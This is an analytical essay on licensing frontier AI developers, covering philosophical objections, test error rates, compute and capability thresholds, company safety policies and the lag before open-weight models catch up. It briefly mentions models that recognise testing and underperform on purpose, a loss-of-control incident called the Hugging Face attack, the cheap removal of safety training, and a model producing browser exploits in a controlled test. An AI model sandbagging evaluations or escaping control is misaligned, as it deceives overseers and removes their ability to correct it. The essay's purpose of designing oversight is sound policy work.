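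*Parental Licensing as Harm Reduction* (Shields, 2020) reviews two common objections to LaFollette. The philosopher S. Matthew Liao thinks people have a human right to become biological parents, and that a competence test puts an obstacle in their way. Michael Sandmire and Michael Wald object that child abuse is fairly rare, so any test would fail large numbers of people who would have been good parents. Making the test stricter to catch more abusers would also fail more innocent people.

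Shields replies that both objections depend on how strong the right to be a parent is. Refusing a licence to good parents is terrible only if it wrongs them badly, and he thinks a child's claim not to be abused is stronger than an adult's claim to raise a child. This reply works even better for AI. Many people could not have a full life without children, but nobody needs to train a frontier model to have one, so a company has no comparable right to train one.

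But wrongly refusing a developer a licence can harm people other than the developer. If the company would have helped to cure a disease, much of the harm falls on patients. Sandmire and Wald's objection therefore still matters for AI, but because of lost benefits rather than violated rights.

Shields is more worried about what officials would do with the power to license. Governments in Australia and Canada took Indigenous children from their families on the pretext of protecting or educating them, and he expects a real scheme for licensing parents to have similar effects. He also warns that people would try to avoid the test. If officials took babies from unlicensed parents, some pregnant women might stay away from doctors. Likewise, a developer that expected to be refused might hide a training run or evidence of a fault, and the public would then be less safe than if no licence were required.

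### A test that errs one time in five

LaFollette explains in a footnote when a crude test is better than none. A test can meet that standard even if many of the people who pass it are unsafe, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose 20 companies apply to train frontier models, and 4 of them are unfit. The test gives the wrong answer one time in five, whether the company is fit or not. On average it passes 12.8 of the 16 fit companies and 0.8 of the 4 unfit ones. Unfit companies make up 20 per cent of applicants but about 6 per cent (0.8/13.6) of licence holders.

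Even if a test has an independent 80 per cent chance of catching each of four unfit companies, the chance that it catches all four is 0.8^4, or about 41 per cent, so the chance that at least one of them gets a licence is about 59 per cent.

| | Test errs one time in five | Test errs one time in a hundred |
|---|---|---|
| Unfit companies licensed, on average | 0.8 of 4 | 0.04 of 4 |
| Fit companies refused, on average | 3.2 of 16 | 0.16 of 16 |
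| Unfit share of licensed companies | About 6% | About 0.25% |
| Chance of licensing at least one unfit company | 59% | About 4% |

For most activities, the share of licence holders who are unfit matters most. If 6 per cent of licensed drivers are unfit instead of 20 per cent, there will be far fewer crashes, and each crash harms only a few people. But if one unfit developer could do irreversible harm to everyone, the chance of licensing at least one matters more. A test that seems good when judged by the share will then license at least one unfit developer more often than not.

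The chance of a catastrophe is lower than 59 per cent, because an unfit developer may not cause one. Suppose each unfit company that trains a model has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Without licensing, the total risk from the four is about 34 per cent. The crude test cuts it to about 8 per cent, and the accurate one to 0.4 per cent. So LaFollette is right that a crude test can be well worth having. But 8 per cent is still far more risk than anyone would accept when boarding an aircraft, even though it is much lower than 34 per cent.

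Even a perfect test might leave too much risk. If each of the 16 fit companies has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the regulator correctly licenses all of them, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 15 per cent. A company can be fit to develop advanced AI only if careful people can do it safely.

A regulator could require a company to pass the test three times. If the errors were independent, the chance of licensing an unfit company would fall from 59 to about 3 per cent, but the regulator would also refuse nearly half of the fit ones. In practice, the errors would probably not be independent, because examiners who have overlooked a type of danger will overlook it all three times.

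Researchers would also struggle to show that a test wrongly passes no more than one unfit company in a hundred. To be 95 per cent confident of that, they would have to try it on about 300 companies already known to be unfit, without a single mistake. There are far fewer than 300 frontier developers, so the accuracy of an overall verdict on fitness would be largely a guess.

### "What makes you boss?"

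The philosopher David Estlund's work suggests that even a licensing board with an excellent test of wisdom might not be entitled to use it. Writing about the *expert/boss fallacy* in Cato Unbound (2006), he considers the idea that economists should get extra votes because they know best which policies work. He compares this to saying, "I'm right about what the law should be. Therefore I should rule," and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

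Estlund doesn't deny that some people know more than others; he objects only to the step from knowledge to authority. *Estlund on Epistocracy*, a critical review of his argument, explains that other defenders of democracy have claimed that political questions have no right answers, or that everyone knows the answers equally well. Estlund is persuaded by neither claim. He points out that if being right were enough to justify authority, we would have to decide whether Catholicism was true before we could say whether Catholics had a right to rule the rest of us.

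He thinks expertise can justify authority only if the claim to expertise is acceptable to a wide range of people whose views are "neither crazy nor vicious", even though many of them will be mistaken. A reasonable person might suspect, for instance, that educated voters share some bias that outweighs the benefit of their education. If that suspicion is reasonable, it defeats their claim to extra power even if it is wrong.

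The same doubt can be raised about AI. The people who know most about frontier models have mostly spent their careers building them, and many own shares in the companies that do. A reasonable person could think this distorts their judgment about which risks are worth taking. Others might suspect that safety researchers chose their field because they were already unusually afraid of AI. If either group's idea of wisdom became the official one, the other group would be asked to accept something it has fair grounds to reject.

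Estlund's question is usually used to challenge the regulator, but it is just as hard for the developer to answer. Even if the head of a laboratory is the wisest person in the industry and correctly believes that the company is the best one to build a very powerful system, it does not follow that the company may expose everyone else to the risk. Anthropic's strategy of leading the field may be a good one, but being more careful than its competitors does not give it authority over the public.

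### The right not to be subject to incompetent power

Jason Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, accepts most of what Estlund says but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He begins with three juries. One ignores the evidence, another relies on wishful thinking and bizarre conspiracy theories, and the third convicts a man because he is a Muslim. Brennan thinks it would be unjust to enforce any of these verdicts, even if the defendant were guilty. He concludes that nobody should lose life, liberty or property by force because of a decision made by incompetent or morally unreasonable people, or made in an incompetent or unreasonable way.

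He calls this the competence principle and applies it to voters. Elections also have serious consequences that people cannot escape, so he would require citizens to pass an exam before voting. Philosophers call a system that gives power to people with knowledge an epistocracy.

Brennan thinks he avoids Estlund's fallacy because he claims only that incompetent people should not be bosses, not that experts should be. His principle can disqualify someone from power without ranking everyone else or determining who should have power instead.

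Estlund's objection applies again when someone has to write the exam. Everyone may agree that some voters are incompetent and still disagree about where incompetence begins. Should voters have to understand economics if the most important issue is civil liberties? Is a woman incompetent if she knows nothing about the candidates but sensibly follows the advice of her well-informed sister? Brennan concedes, for the sake of argument, that an exam might therefore be unjust. But he thinks it would be no more unjust than a minimum voting age, also a crude cutoff that excludes some capable 17-year-olds, and that letting incompetent people decide is worse.

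The argument is clever, but its comparison with age is weaker than it looks, because everyone who lives long enough passes an age limit and no official can set it to keep out a particular group. Brennan admits that parties and interest groups would try to capture an exam, and that nobody knows how well one would work. He suggests trying one in a single American state first.

Brennan's principle is about decisions imposed by force, so it does not apply directly to AI developers. It applies first to the licensing board, which would threaten people with prison as a company training a model does not, and the board's own competence is a separate problem. But Brennan defends the principle partly by arguing that it is wrong to expose people to undue risk, and that argument does apply to developers. He imagines a doctor who chooses a drug by consulting a witchdoctor, who reads the letters in a bowl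 of alphabet soup. The doctor has done something wrong even if the drug turns out to be the right one. A laboratory that skips its safety tests has done something similar, even if no harm results.

Brennan also insists that every important decision be made competently, even if the people making it are usually competent. A jury's good decisions in other cases don't excuse a bad decision in yours. If he is right, a company's good record cannot excuse one careless training run, and a licence that it earns once and keeps for years is not enough.

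### A hazardous activity and a vote

The case for licensing AI developers is stronger than the case for licensing voters, partly because a refused developer loses less than a refused voter. Someone who loses the vote must still obey the law but no longer has an equal say in making it. A company that cannot train a frontier model loses a business opportunity, but its owners and staff are still equal citizens who can vote, campaign against the rule and sue the regulator. LaFollette makes a similar point about would-be parents refused a licence, who would lose one opportunity and keep all their other freedoms.

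Individual competence also matters more for AI developers than for voters. One ignorant voter among millions will almost never change an election, as Brennan admits, and sensible votes can outweigh a foolish one, but if one AI company lets a dangerous model escape, the care taken by fifteen others cannot make up for it. Developers are also more like a jury than an electorate because there are only a dozen or two companies to examine, whereas examining every voter would be a huge and intrusive undertaking.

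People disagree about what makes a good driver or surgeon, but hardly anyone thinks this makes driving tests or medical exams illegitimate. Estlund requires a justification that reasonable people could accept, even if not everybody agrees with the test. "You may not do this to others until you show you can do it safely" is a good candidate. A licence for today's frontier models can probably meet that standard.

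The comparison with driving fails if AI becomes as powerful as its developers expect. Unlike a driving licence, a licence to build a system that could outthink every government might give its holder power over everyone else, as Jeremy Howard feared. The board would then be choosing who gets that power. Calling this a safety licence would not answer Estlund's question, and neither would proving that the chosen company was wise.

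Estlund's objection is therefore weakest for the models where a licence is most workable, and strongest for superintelligence. People who would hold every developer back can also argue that even a company able to build superintelligence safely would need more than a certificate of competence to be entitled to do so.

### Refusing only the plainly unfit

People who cannot agree on a measure of fitness might still agree on who lacks it. LaFollette argues this way about licensing parents. He admits we cannot draw a precise line between good parents and slightly worse ones, but says we don't need to, because the aim is to exclude only the very bad. People argue about how much freedom a child should have, but not about whether someone who severely beats a child is an adequate parent.

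An AI regulator could refuse licences to companies with obvious failings, such as hiding incidents. This avoids Estlund's objection better than trying to find the wisest applicant, since a reasonable person would struggle to defend such failings. It also gives officials less room to favour companies they like.

LaFollette, however, moves rather quickly from recognising a bad parent to predicting who will be one. We know that a parent who beats a child is unfit because the beating has already happened. A company's worst faults may likewise become obvious only after they cause harm. OpenAI's top ranking for risk assessment, for example, gave no warning of the attack on Hugging Face.

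Suppose that three of the four unfit companies in the example are plainly unfit and the fourth has a subtle fault that no examiner knows to look for. A test for plain unfitness will always catch the first three and miss the fourth. It misses only a quarter of the unfit companies, which is nearly as good as the test that errs one time in five, but an unfit company is now certain to get a licence, instead of 59 per cent likely. Refusing plainly unfit companies is easy to justify and well worth doing, but it gives little reason to trust the companies that remain.

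### Agreeing on requirements but not on reasons

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) noted that people often agree on a rule while disagreeing about why it is right. One person wants to protect an endangered species because nature has value in itself, another because the species keeps an ecosystem stable, and a third because it might yield a medicine. All three can vote for the same law. Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement.

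His best example is the United States Sentencing Commission, which had to write guidelines for punishing crimes. Some people wanted its seven members to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others wanted sentences that would deter crime at a reasonable cost, but nobody had evidence detailed enough to work those out. The commission gave up on theory and based its guidelines mainly on the average sentences that judges had given.

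Agreements of this kind are possible in AI. People who fear human extinction, cybercrime or Chinese espionage can all support a rule that developers must protect their weights from theft, without having to define wisdom. The advocacy group ARI proposes that a regulator start from companies' best existing practices, which is close to what the sentencing commission did. But the commission could draw on centuries of sentencing, while AI companies have been securing frontier models for only a few years. Sunstein also warns that the commission may have copied the ignorance or prejudice in past sentences, and a young industry's habits could be just as bad.

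Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, advises people who disagree about an abstraction to move to something more particular. Lawmakers often do the reverse, agreeing that a rule should be "reasonable" or provide "a margin of safety" and leaving officials who took no part in the bargain to decide what the words mean. A law that required developers to show "adequate wisdom" would also leave its meaning to officials. It might pass easily because everyone could read their own view into it, but the dispute over what it meant would begin when the first developer applied for a licence.

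*Bridging the Gap* (2021) applies Sunstein's idea to AI policy as a way for people worried about present harms to work with people worried about future ones. It recommends such agreements when a disagreement looks intractable and the practical problem is urgent. It also warns that they are stopgaps and can break down suddenly because nobody has worked out their limits. The worst result would be an agreement on a vague principle such as "responsible AI development", which would hide the disagreement and give companies no guidance on what to do.

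An agreement on AI would probably break down when a company met every requirement and asked to train a model far more capable than any before it. People who mainly fear cybercrime would say yes, because the company had done what they asked, but people who fear extinction would say no, because they never thought the requirements were enough. The agreement would set the minimum requirements for a licence without settling whether meeting them is enough to earn one.

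Sunstein thinks these agreements also make defeat easier to bear, since people who lose a case "lose a decision, but not the world" and may win the next one. That is an advantage in most of politics, but it is little comfort to someone who believes the decision could lead to a permanent catastrophe.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is unclear. Licensing puts that burden on developers, who create the risk and know most about the model.

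Estlund's argument seems to suggest that a government that threatens people with fines or prison has to justify itself to them, so perhaps the regulator should have to prove that a company is unfit. The government's burden can fit with a burden on applicants, because the two concern different decisions. Lawmakers first have to justify requiring a licence by showing that the activity is dangerous enough. Each applicant then has to show that it can do the activity safely. Driving licences work this way. The state needed a good reason to require them, but it does not have to prove that a particular learner is a bad driver.

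LaFollette accepts that a licence is a prior restraint, meaning it stops people who have done nothing wrong. He thinks this is justified when the restraint is small compared with the harm it prevents. But some of the people who lose from a delay to AI are patients, and for them the restraint may not be small. A regulator that refuses every doubtful application also imposes a risk, even if it is less visible.

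Even if the company bears the burden of proof, the outcome depends on the standard of proof, and somebody has to choose it. That brings back much of the problem of measurement. In the example, an applicant is 80 per cent likely to be fit before taking the test and 94 per cent likely after passing it once. A regulator that required 90 per cent confidence would license every company that passed once, while one that required 95 per cent would license none of them. Three independent passes would raise the figure to 99.6 per cent.

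People who disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be will choose different numbers. Nobody can meet a standard of certainty, so requiring it again turns the licence into a prohibition. Shifting the burden of proof to developers is still a good rule because it gives them a reason to produce evidence that only they can produce, but it doesn't determine how much evidence a regulator should require.

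### A fair procedure that can be revised

People who cannot agree on a standard might still agree on a fair way to set and revise one. A panel could publish draft criteria, hear objections, give reasons for its decisions and review the criteria every year. Companies could appeal its decisions. Sunstein values agreements that stay open to new facts, which is especially important in AI because the field changes so fast.

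Fairness alone is not enough to justify a licensing procedure. Brennan reports Estlund's point that a coin toss is a perfectly fair way to decide. We wouldn't license AI developers by lottery, because we also want the procedure to make good decisions, and we can't tell whether it does without some idea of what a good decision is.

Procedures that are fair to applicants can endanger everyone else. LaFollette would let parents who fail reapply easily and repeatedly, so that good parents would eventually pass. If the four unfit AI companies could each take the test three times, with independent results, the chance that at least one passes would rise from 59 to 93 per cent. A regulator could reduce this risk by making a company show what it has changed before it tries again.

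Revising the licensing criteria depends on learning from mistakes, and wrongful refusals are easier to see than wrongly granted licences. A fit company that is refused will complain, publish its test results and perhaps go to court, while an unfit company that gets a licence will keep quiet, and nobody may find out until something goes wrong. A regulator that adjusts its criteria in response to the errors it hears about will therefore tend to make them too lenient.

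The best remedy is probably to license in stages, as some places do with new drivers. A company would start with models whose failures people could repair, and each licence would expire after a year. Even if a new, independent test at renewal was no better than the old one, the average number of unfit licensees would fall from 0.8 to 0.16. The regulator would also collect evidence about how each company behaves under pressure. Brennan's proposal to try voter exams in one state before extending them is sensible for the same reason.

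A company's record can justify a licence without an agreed measure of wisdom if people can repair the model's failures. Reasonable people can accept the licence requirements for different reasons, and the regulator can correct its mistakes, whether it wrongly granted a licence or wrongly refused one. The record is not enough for the first model whose failure could be irreversible, because it would cover only models whose failures could be repaired. The regulator might then be able to justify refusing a licence but not granting one.

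## Where a threshold could be set, and how often it would be wrong

Licensing in stages depends on a line between models whose failures people could repair and those whose failures might be irreversible. Nobody can observe that line directly, so lawmakers and companies have to rely on the computation used in training, the model's performance in tests, its estimated risk, or the size of its developer.

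Any of these thresholds can include a harmless model, which burdens its developer for nothing, or miss a dangerous one. Nobody knows how often either error happens, because there is no list of known dangerous models to check a threshold against. But some errors are predictable enough to calculate.

| Threshold | When it is known | Ways round it | Wrongly includes | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | More efficient methods; leaving some work out of the count | Large models with outdated methods | Small, efficient models; models that gain ability by thinking for longer |
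| Tested capability | During or after training | Half-hearted testing | Models that do well in tests but would fail in practice | Abilities that nobody tested for |
| Estimated risk | After testing, and only roughly | Favourable assumptions | Models whose dangers experts exaggerate | Harms that nobody imagined |
| Size or spending of the developer | Before training, from the accounts | Splitting the company; moving costs to a partner | Rich companies with harmless projects | Small companies that cheaply repeat what a large one has done |

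### Training compute

In a 2024 paper, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that compute is the best available measure for picking out models that deserve attention, because it tracks capability, developers can estimate it early, and outsiders can check it. But they would use a compute threshold only as a first filter, to decide which developers must notify the government and test their models. The test results would help determine which safeguards a model needs.

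Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, says that a compute threshold does not affect most of the industry, since only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. He assumes that computing power will keep driving progress, and says his proposals would be much less attractive if researchers found significantly better training methods.

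Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. The model with 400 billion weights took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train, which falls between the European threshold of 10^25 and the American states' 10^26. If methods become three times more efficient each year, a developer could train an equally capable model two years later with a ninth of the compute, or 4 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds.

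Three is a round number used for convenience. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several estimates. In one, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which makes methods about 2.7 times more efficient each year. The table applies these figures to the example.

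| Time for the required compute to halve | Compute for the same ability after two years | When it falls below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 14.3 months | 1.1 × 10^25 | After about 26 months |
| 8.4 months | 5.0 × 10^24 | After about 16 months |
| 4.5 months | 8.9 × 10^23 | After about 8 months |

The bottom row may now be closer to the truth. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack, recently estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. If efficiency has sped up as much as progress in general, the required compute halves about every four months.

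These estimates are uncertain, and results from individual examples vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measured how much models trained with the same amount of compute improved from year to year, and found gains of 0.1 to 1.6 units on its capability scale.

The gains also depend on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token, might make a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times more efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times more efficient. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 came from two innovations whose benefits grow with scale: the transformer, which is the design behind today's language models,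 and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. A frontier developer may therefore gain more from new methods than a small laboratory does, and the savings in the table might be smaller for smaller training runs.

A fixed threshold can also become too low as the largest models grow. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used for these models has grown about fivefold a year, and the largest runs have probably passed 10^26 operations. A threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models therefore has to rise, as Belfield expected in 2024, whereas one meant to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability has to fall as methods improve.

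If both kinds of threshold started at 10^26, the first would rise to 2.5 × 10^27 after two years, while the second would fall to about 1.4 × 10^25. The first would then be about 180 times the second. Lawmakers who do not say which kind they want cannot tell whether their number has become too high or too low. The second kind is better for a rule meant to prevent catastrophe, because a model that could help someone start a pandemic does not become safer when a better model comes out.

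### Reasoning, distillation and what to count

A model can also become more capable after training if it generates more reasoning before it answers. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per weight, so a model with 400 billion weights performs about 8 × 10^17 operations to write a million tokens of reasoning. That is less than a forty-millionth of its training compute, and none of it counts towards the threshold. A user who pays for more reasoning may therefore get much more capability from the model without changing its legal status.

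The problem appeared with the first models to work this way, in September 2024, the same month that Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) notes that OpenAI's o1 was far better than other models at mathematics and coding. The smaller o1-mini could also beat many frontier models at those tasks, though it would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold.

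Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, creates another gap. Suppose the 400-billion-weight model acts as teacher and writes 5 trillion tokens of training text for a student with 30 billion weights. Training the student takes 0.9 × 10^24 operations, writing the text takes 4 × 10^24, and training the teacher took 36 × 10^24. The student's total is therefore 0.9, 4.9 or 41 × 10^24 operations, depending on which of these the law counts, and only the last total is above 10^25.

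Ball and Ramakrishnan list several similar questions. Should a developer count a training run twice if it fails and has to restart from an earlier point? Should it count work on an experimental technique that turns out not to help? If a large model discovers a better design, does a small model that uses it count as large? Lawmakers could answer all of these, but states might answer them differently, so the same model could be above the threshold in one state and below it in another. Developers would also have a reason to choose whichever method of counting kept them below the threshold.

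According to the California Assembly's analysis of SB 1047, the bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It also covered any model made by further training a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The cost condition would have kept the law from covering more and more ordinary models as computing became cheaper, but it would also have exempted a dangerous model once training it cost $100 million or less.

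### What companies test for

A capability threshold deals with the danger more directly. Most frontier developers already set some in published policies, which describe the abilities they consider dangerous and what they will do when a model reaches them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of twelve companies as of December 2025. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

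A company usually begins with a threat model, a plausible account of how its AI could lead to disaster, and then works out which abilities the AI would need. The most common threat models are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The table gives some of the thresholds.

| Policy | Example of a threshold | What reaching it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Significant help for people with a basic technical background to obtain and use weapons of mass destruction | Stronger security and stronger safeguards on use |
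| OpenAI, version 2, "High" | Meaningful help for novices to create a known biological or chemical threat | Security controls during development; safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, version 2, "Critical" | Help for an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat | Safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Help for people with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm | Security and deployment measures |
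| Meta | A model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | An end to development if Meta cannot reduce the risk |

The companies use different baselines for similar thresholds. OpenAI compares its model's help with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Meta asks what its model would uniquely make possible. If a competitor had already released an equally dangerous model, Meta could argue that its own no longer met the threshold. Such a threshold could become easier to stay below as competitors released more dangerous models.

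Most companies describe their thresholds in words, so someone has to decide what "significant" or "meaningful" help is. Magic and xAI rely more on numerical scores, which are harder to dispute afterwards, but what they mean for the outside world is less clear.

A company can act without proof that a model has reached a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached its threshold for weapons. This rule is sensible because it treats doubt about a test as a reason for caution, but it works only if the company is willing to accept the burden of the extra protections.

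### What happened to the promise to pause

In its September 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the matching safeguards in place in time. Version 2.2 still included conditions for stopping development. The third version, published in February 2026, no longer committed Anthropic to pausing regardless of what other companies were doing. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and relies more on published plans and regular reports about risk.

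The second version of OpenAI's policy, from April 2025, lets the company adjust its safeguard requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable protections.

A capability threshold can therefore become much weaker without anyone moving it. Anthropic could keep the same definition of a dangerous ability but change what it would do when a model had it. The change also made the policy more honest, since a company should not promise to stop while others continue if it no longer intends to. But it weakens the case for relying on company thresholds instead of law.

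### Why a test can miss a dangerous ability

A test can prove that a model is able to do something but not that it is unable to, because the testers may have given it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. Only seven of the twelve policies that METR compared describe how the company will try to bring out a model's full abilities. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested and may do badly on purpose.

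Testers can also miss a capability if they make too few attempts. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in a hundred tries. If testers try it 50 times, there is about a 61 per cent chance (0.99^50) that they never see it succeed. A user who tries 1,000 times will almost certainly see it succeed at least once. The testers' report of no successes would be accurate, but it would make the model seem safer than it is.

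A model's abilities also change after a test. Developers can connect it to new tools or give it more computing time for each answer, and if the weights are public, anyone can retrain it. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite researchers who removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. A test of the original model is therefore weak evidence of how altered copies will behave.

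A developer that tests only occasionally needs to set its threshold below the level that is actually dangerous. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year and methods become 2.7 times more efficient, compute adjusted for efficiency grows about 13-fold a year, or nearly fourfold in six months. A company that tested every six months would then have to act when its model reached about a quarter of the dangerous level of adjusted compute. A threshold that low would also catch many models that never became dangerous.

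In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. A regulator trying to detect recursive self-improvement would most need to measure those abilities.

Toh and Jain still rank tests of dangerous abilities above general benchmarks, and benchmarks above compute, as measures of what a model can do. The better measures are also more expensive. Toh and Jain would use compute only to set a minimum level of control, which later tests could raise but not lower.

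### How much risk is too much

Compute and capability are both proxies for risk, so it might seem better to limit risk directly. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2024) examines this idea. For instance, a company might decide that its model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack larger than a given size by more than a set amount. The company would then have to state openly how much danger it was prepared to impose on other people, which a capability threshold doesn't require.

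Whether a model exceeds a risk limit can depend on a guess about how many terrorist groups will attempt an attack, which tests of the model don't measure. Suppose society will tolerate one extra biological attack every 50 years, or 0.02 a year, and testers find that a model would raise a group's chance of success from 1 to 2 per cent. If ten groups each attempt one attack a year, the model adds 0.1 attacks a year, five times the limit. If only one group does, it adds 0.01, half the limit.

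Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend that companies use risk limits to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds for decisions. They think governments should ultimately set the risk limits. Experts know most about what a model can do, but they have no special right to decide how many deaths the public should tolerate, and this arrangement would at least keep those two questions separate.

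### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the companies that make the most powerful models, which would avoid much of the trouble with measuring the models themselves. The law might cover companies that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing. Governments often regulate banks and insurers this way, because their products change too quickly for each to have its own rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier.

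The main advantage of a rule that applies to the company is that it can cover dangers that do not belong to any one model. An employee could sabotage the company's safety systems, or a thief could steal a new training method that would help a rival build its own model. Such a rule also applies during training, when dangerous properties may appear before anyone has finished measuring the model.

Spending thresholds also have an advantage over revenue thresholds because they cover start-ups that have billions from investors but no sales. They can still misclassify large companies, since a firm that spends $2 billion improving its advertisements may be much less dangerous than one that spends $80 million on biology.

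Better methods would also weaken a spending threshold. Suppose a model costs $300 million to train today. If the required compute halves every 8.4 months and the price of computing stays the same, a company could reproduce the model for less than $100 million after about 13 months. That company would probably not be the first to reach a new level of ability, since doing so takes many expensive experiments. Regulating the largest spenders is therefore a good way to cover the first company to reach that level, but a poor way to cover later ones. Covering the first company may matter most for a danger such as loss of control during research, but for biological weapons, each later company with the ability is as much of a worry as the first.

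### California's proposal to lower the line

AB 1, the ASSURE Act, introduced in California on 7 December 2026, combines several of these approaches and would strengthen SB 53. As Mowshowitz summarises it, the bill would lower the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026) explains that the bill would place its strongest duties on developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development.

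With a halving time of 8.4 months, cutting the threshold to a tenth offsets about 28 months of better methods. It would also cover about 18 models instead of three, according to Epoch's count from May. Some of the extra models are probably harmless by now, but the burden of including them would be modest if their developers mainly had to report and assess risks.

Under AB 1, developers would have to assess a frontier model's risk before using it internally and before releasing it, and state-assigned evaluators would oversee large developers. Newsweek reports that California's Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. The threshold would therefore matter more than it does under SB 53, because an official could stop work on models above it.

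Bauer-Kahan says it is unclear whether even the Hugging Face attack met SB 53's definition of an incident that companies must report. AB 1 would widen the definition to include such losses of control. Treating recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk serves a similar purpose, because officials could respond to the process without first predicting a particular number of deaths.

Someone would still have to decide when that process had begun, and a loose definition would cover the way frontier developers already work. A limit based on speed would not be much clearer. If the law set the limit at twice the normal rate of progress, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times would not show whether Anthropic had exceeded it.

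How a law combines its thresholds can matter as much as where it sets them. Suppose that a compute threshold and a spending threshold each catch 80 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly include 30 per cent of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models included |
|---|---|---|
| A model must pass both thresholds | 64% | 9% |
| Passing either threshold is enough | 96% | 51% |

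Small companies tend to have small training runs, so in reality the errors would overlap and the difference between the two rules would be smaller. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers that pass both kinds of threshold, and the same would be true of AB 1's strongest duties. This keeps the burden down, but a dangerous model can fall outside the rules by being either efficient or cheap. The EU partly avoids this problem by letting the Commission designate a model below its compute threshold.

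The right choice depends on what the threshold triggers. A duty to notify the government can apply to many harmless models without doing much damage, so passing either threshold should be enough to trigger it. Requiring a development licence for half of all harmless models would be very expensive. A law could have officials examine any model that passes either threshold, then use a capability test to decide which models need a licence, much as Heim and Koessler suggest.

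### How quickly open models catch up

Even a perfect threshold restricts a capability only until someone outside the rule has it too. The lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of how long that takes. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured it by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each leading open model's score on a general index. On 3 December, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

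Other estimates are a little longer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the average gap at about four months. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report a cybersecurity gap of six to seven months, although some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

By withholding Claude Mythos Preview from the public, Anthropic gave cybersecurity defenders perhaps half a year before a downloadable model came close. Mythos Preview scored 165 on Epoch's index in April 2026. By October, anyone could download GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that scored 160. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in a later *Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

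The real gap may be wider than these figures suggest. Companies often have stronger unreleased models, so the ability may have existed for longer than the public dates show. Open models may also do better on benchmarks than in ordinary work. When Epoch gave models realistic tasks from its staff's work, the open ones struggled even with well-defined tasks that suited the closed ones.

Better methods alone cannot explain how quickly open models catch up. If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability halves every 8.4 months, three months of progress reduces it by only about a fifth. Developers who are three months behind therefore probably need nearly as much compute as the leaders did, unless they distil other companies' models. A compute threshold could cover many of these developers if the government that set it had authority over them.

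California can regulate companies that offer models there, but it cannot stop a laboratory in China from training a model and publishing the weights. On Raschka's figures, removing every Chinese open model would only lengthen the wait from about three months to six, because Ergo would still be available. If the United States restricted its own open models but not China's, the wait would not change.

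A delay of a few months can be very valuable if defenders can finish their work in that time, for example by finding and fixing flaws in widely used software before attackers have the same tools. It is much less useful against a biological threat, since developing and distributing a vaccine could take longer than the delay lasts. To keep the ability to create such a threat out of public hands for years, a threshold would have to bind trailing developers as well as leading ones, including those in other countries.

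## What licensing has achieved for nuclear power, dangerous pathogens, aircraft and drugs

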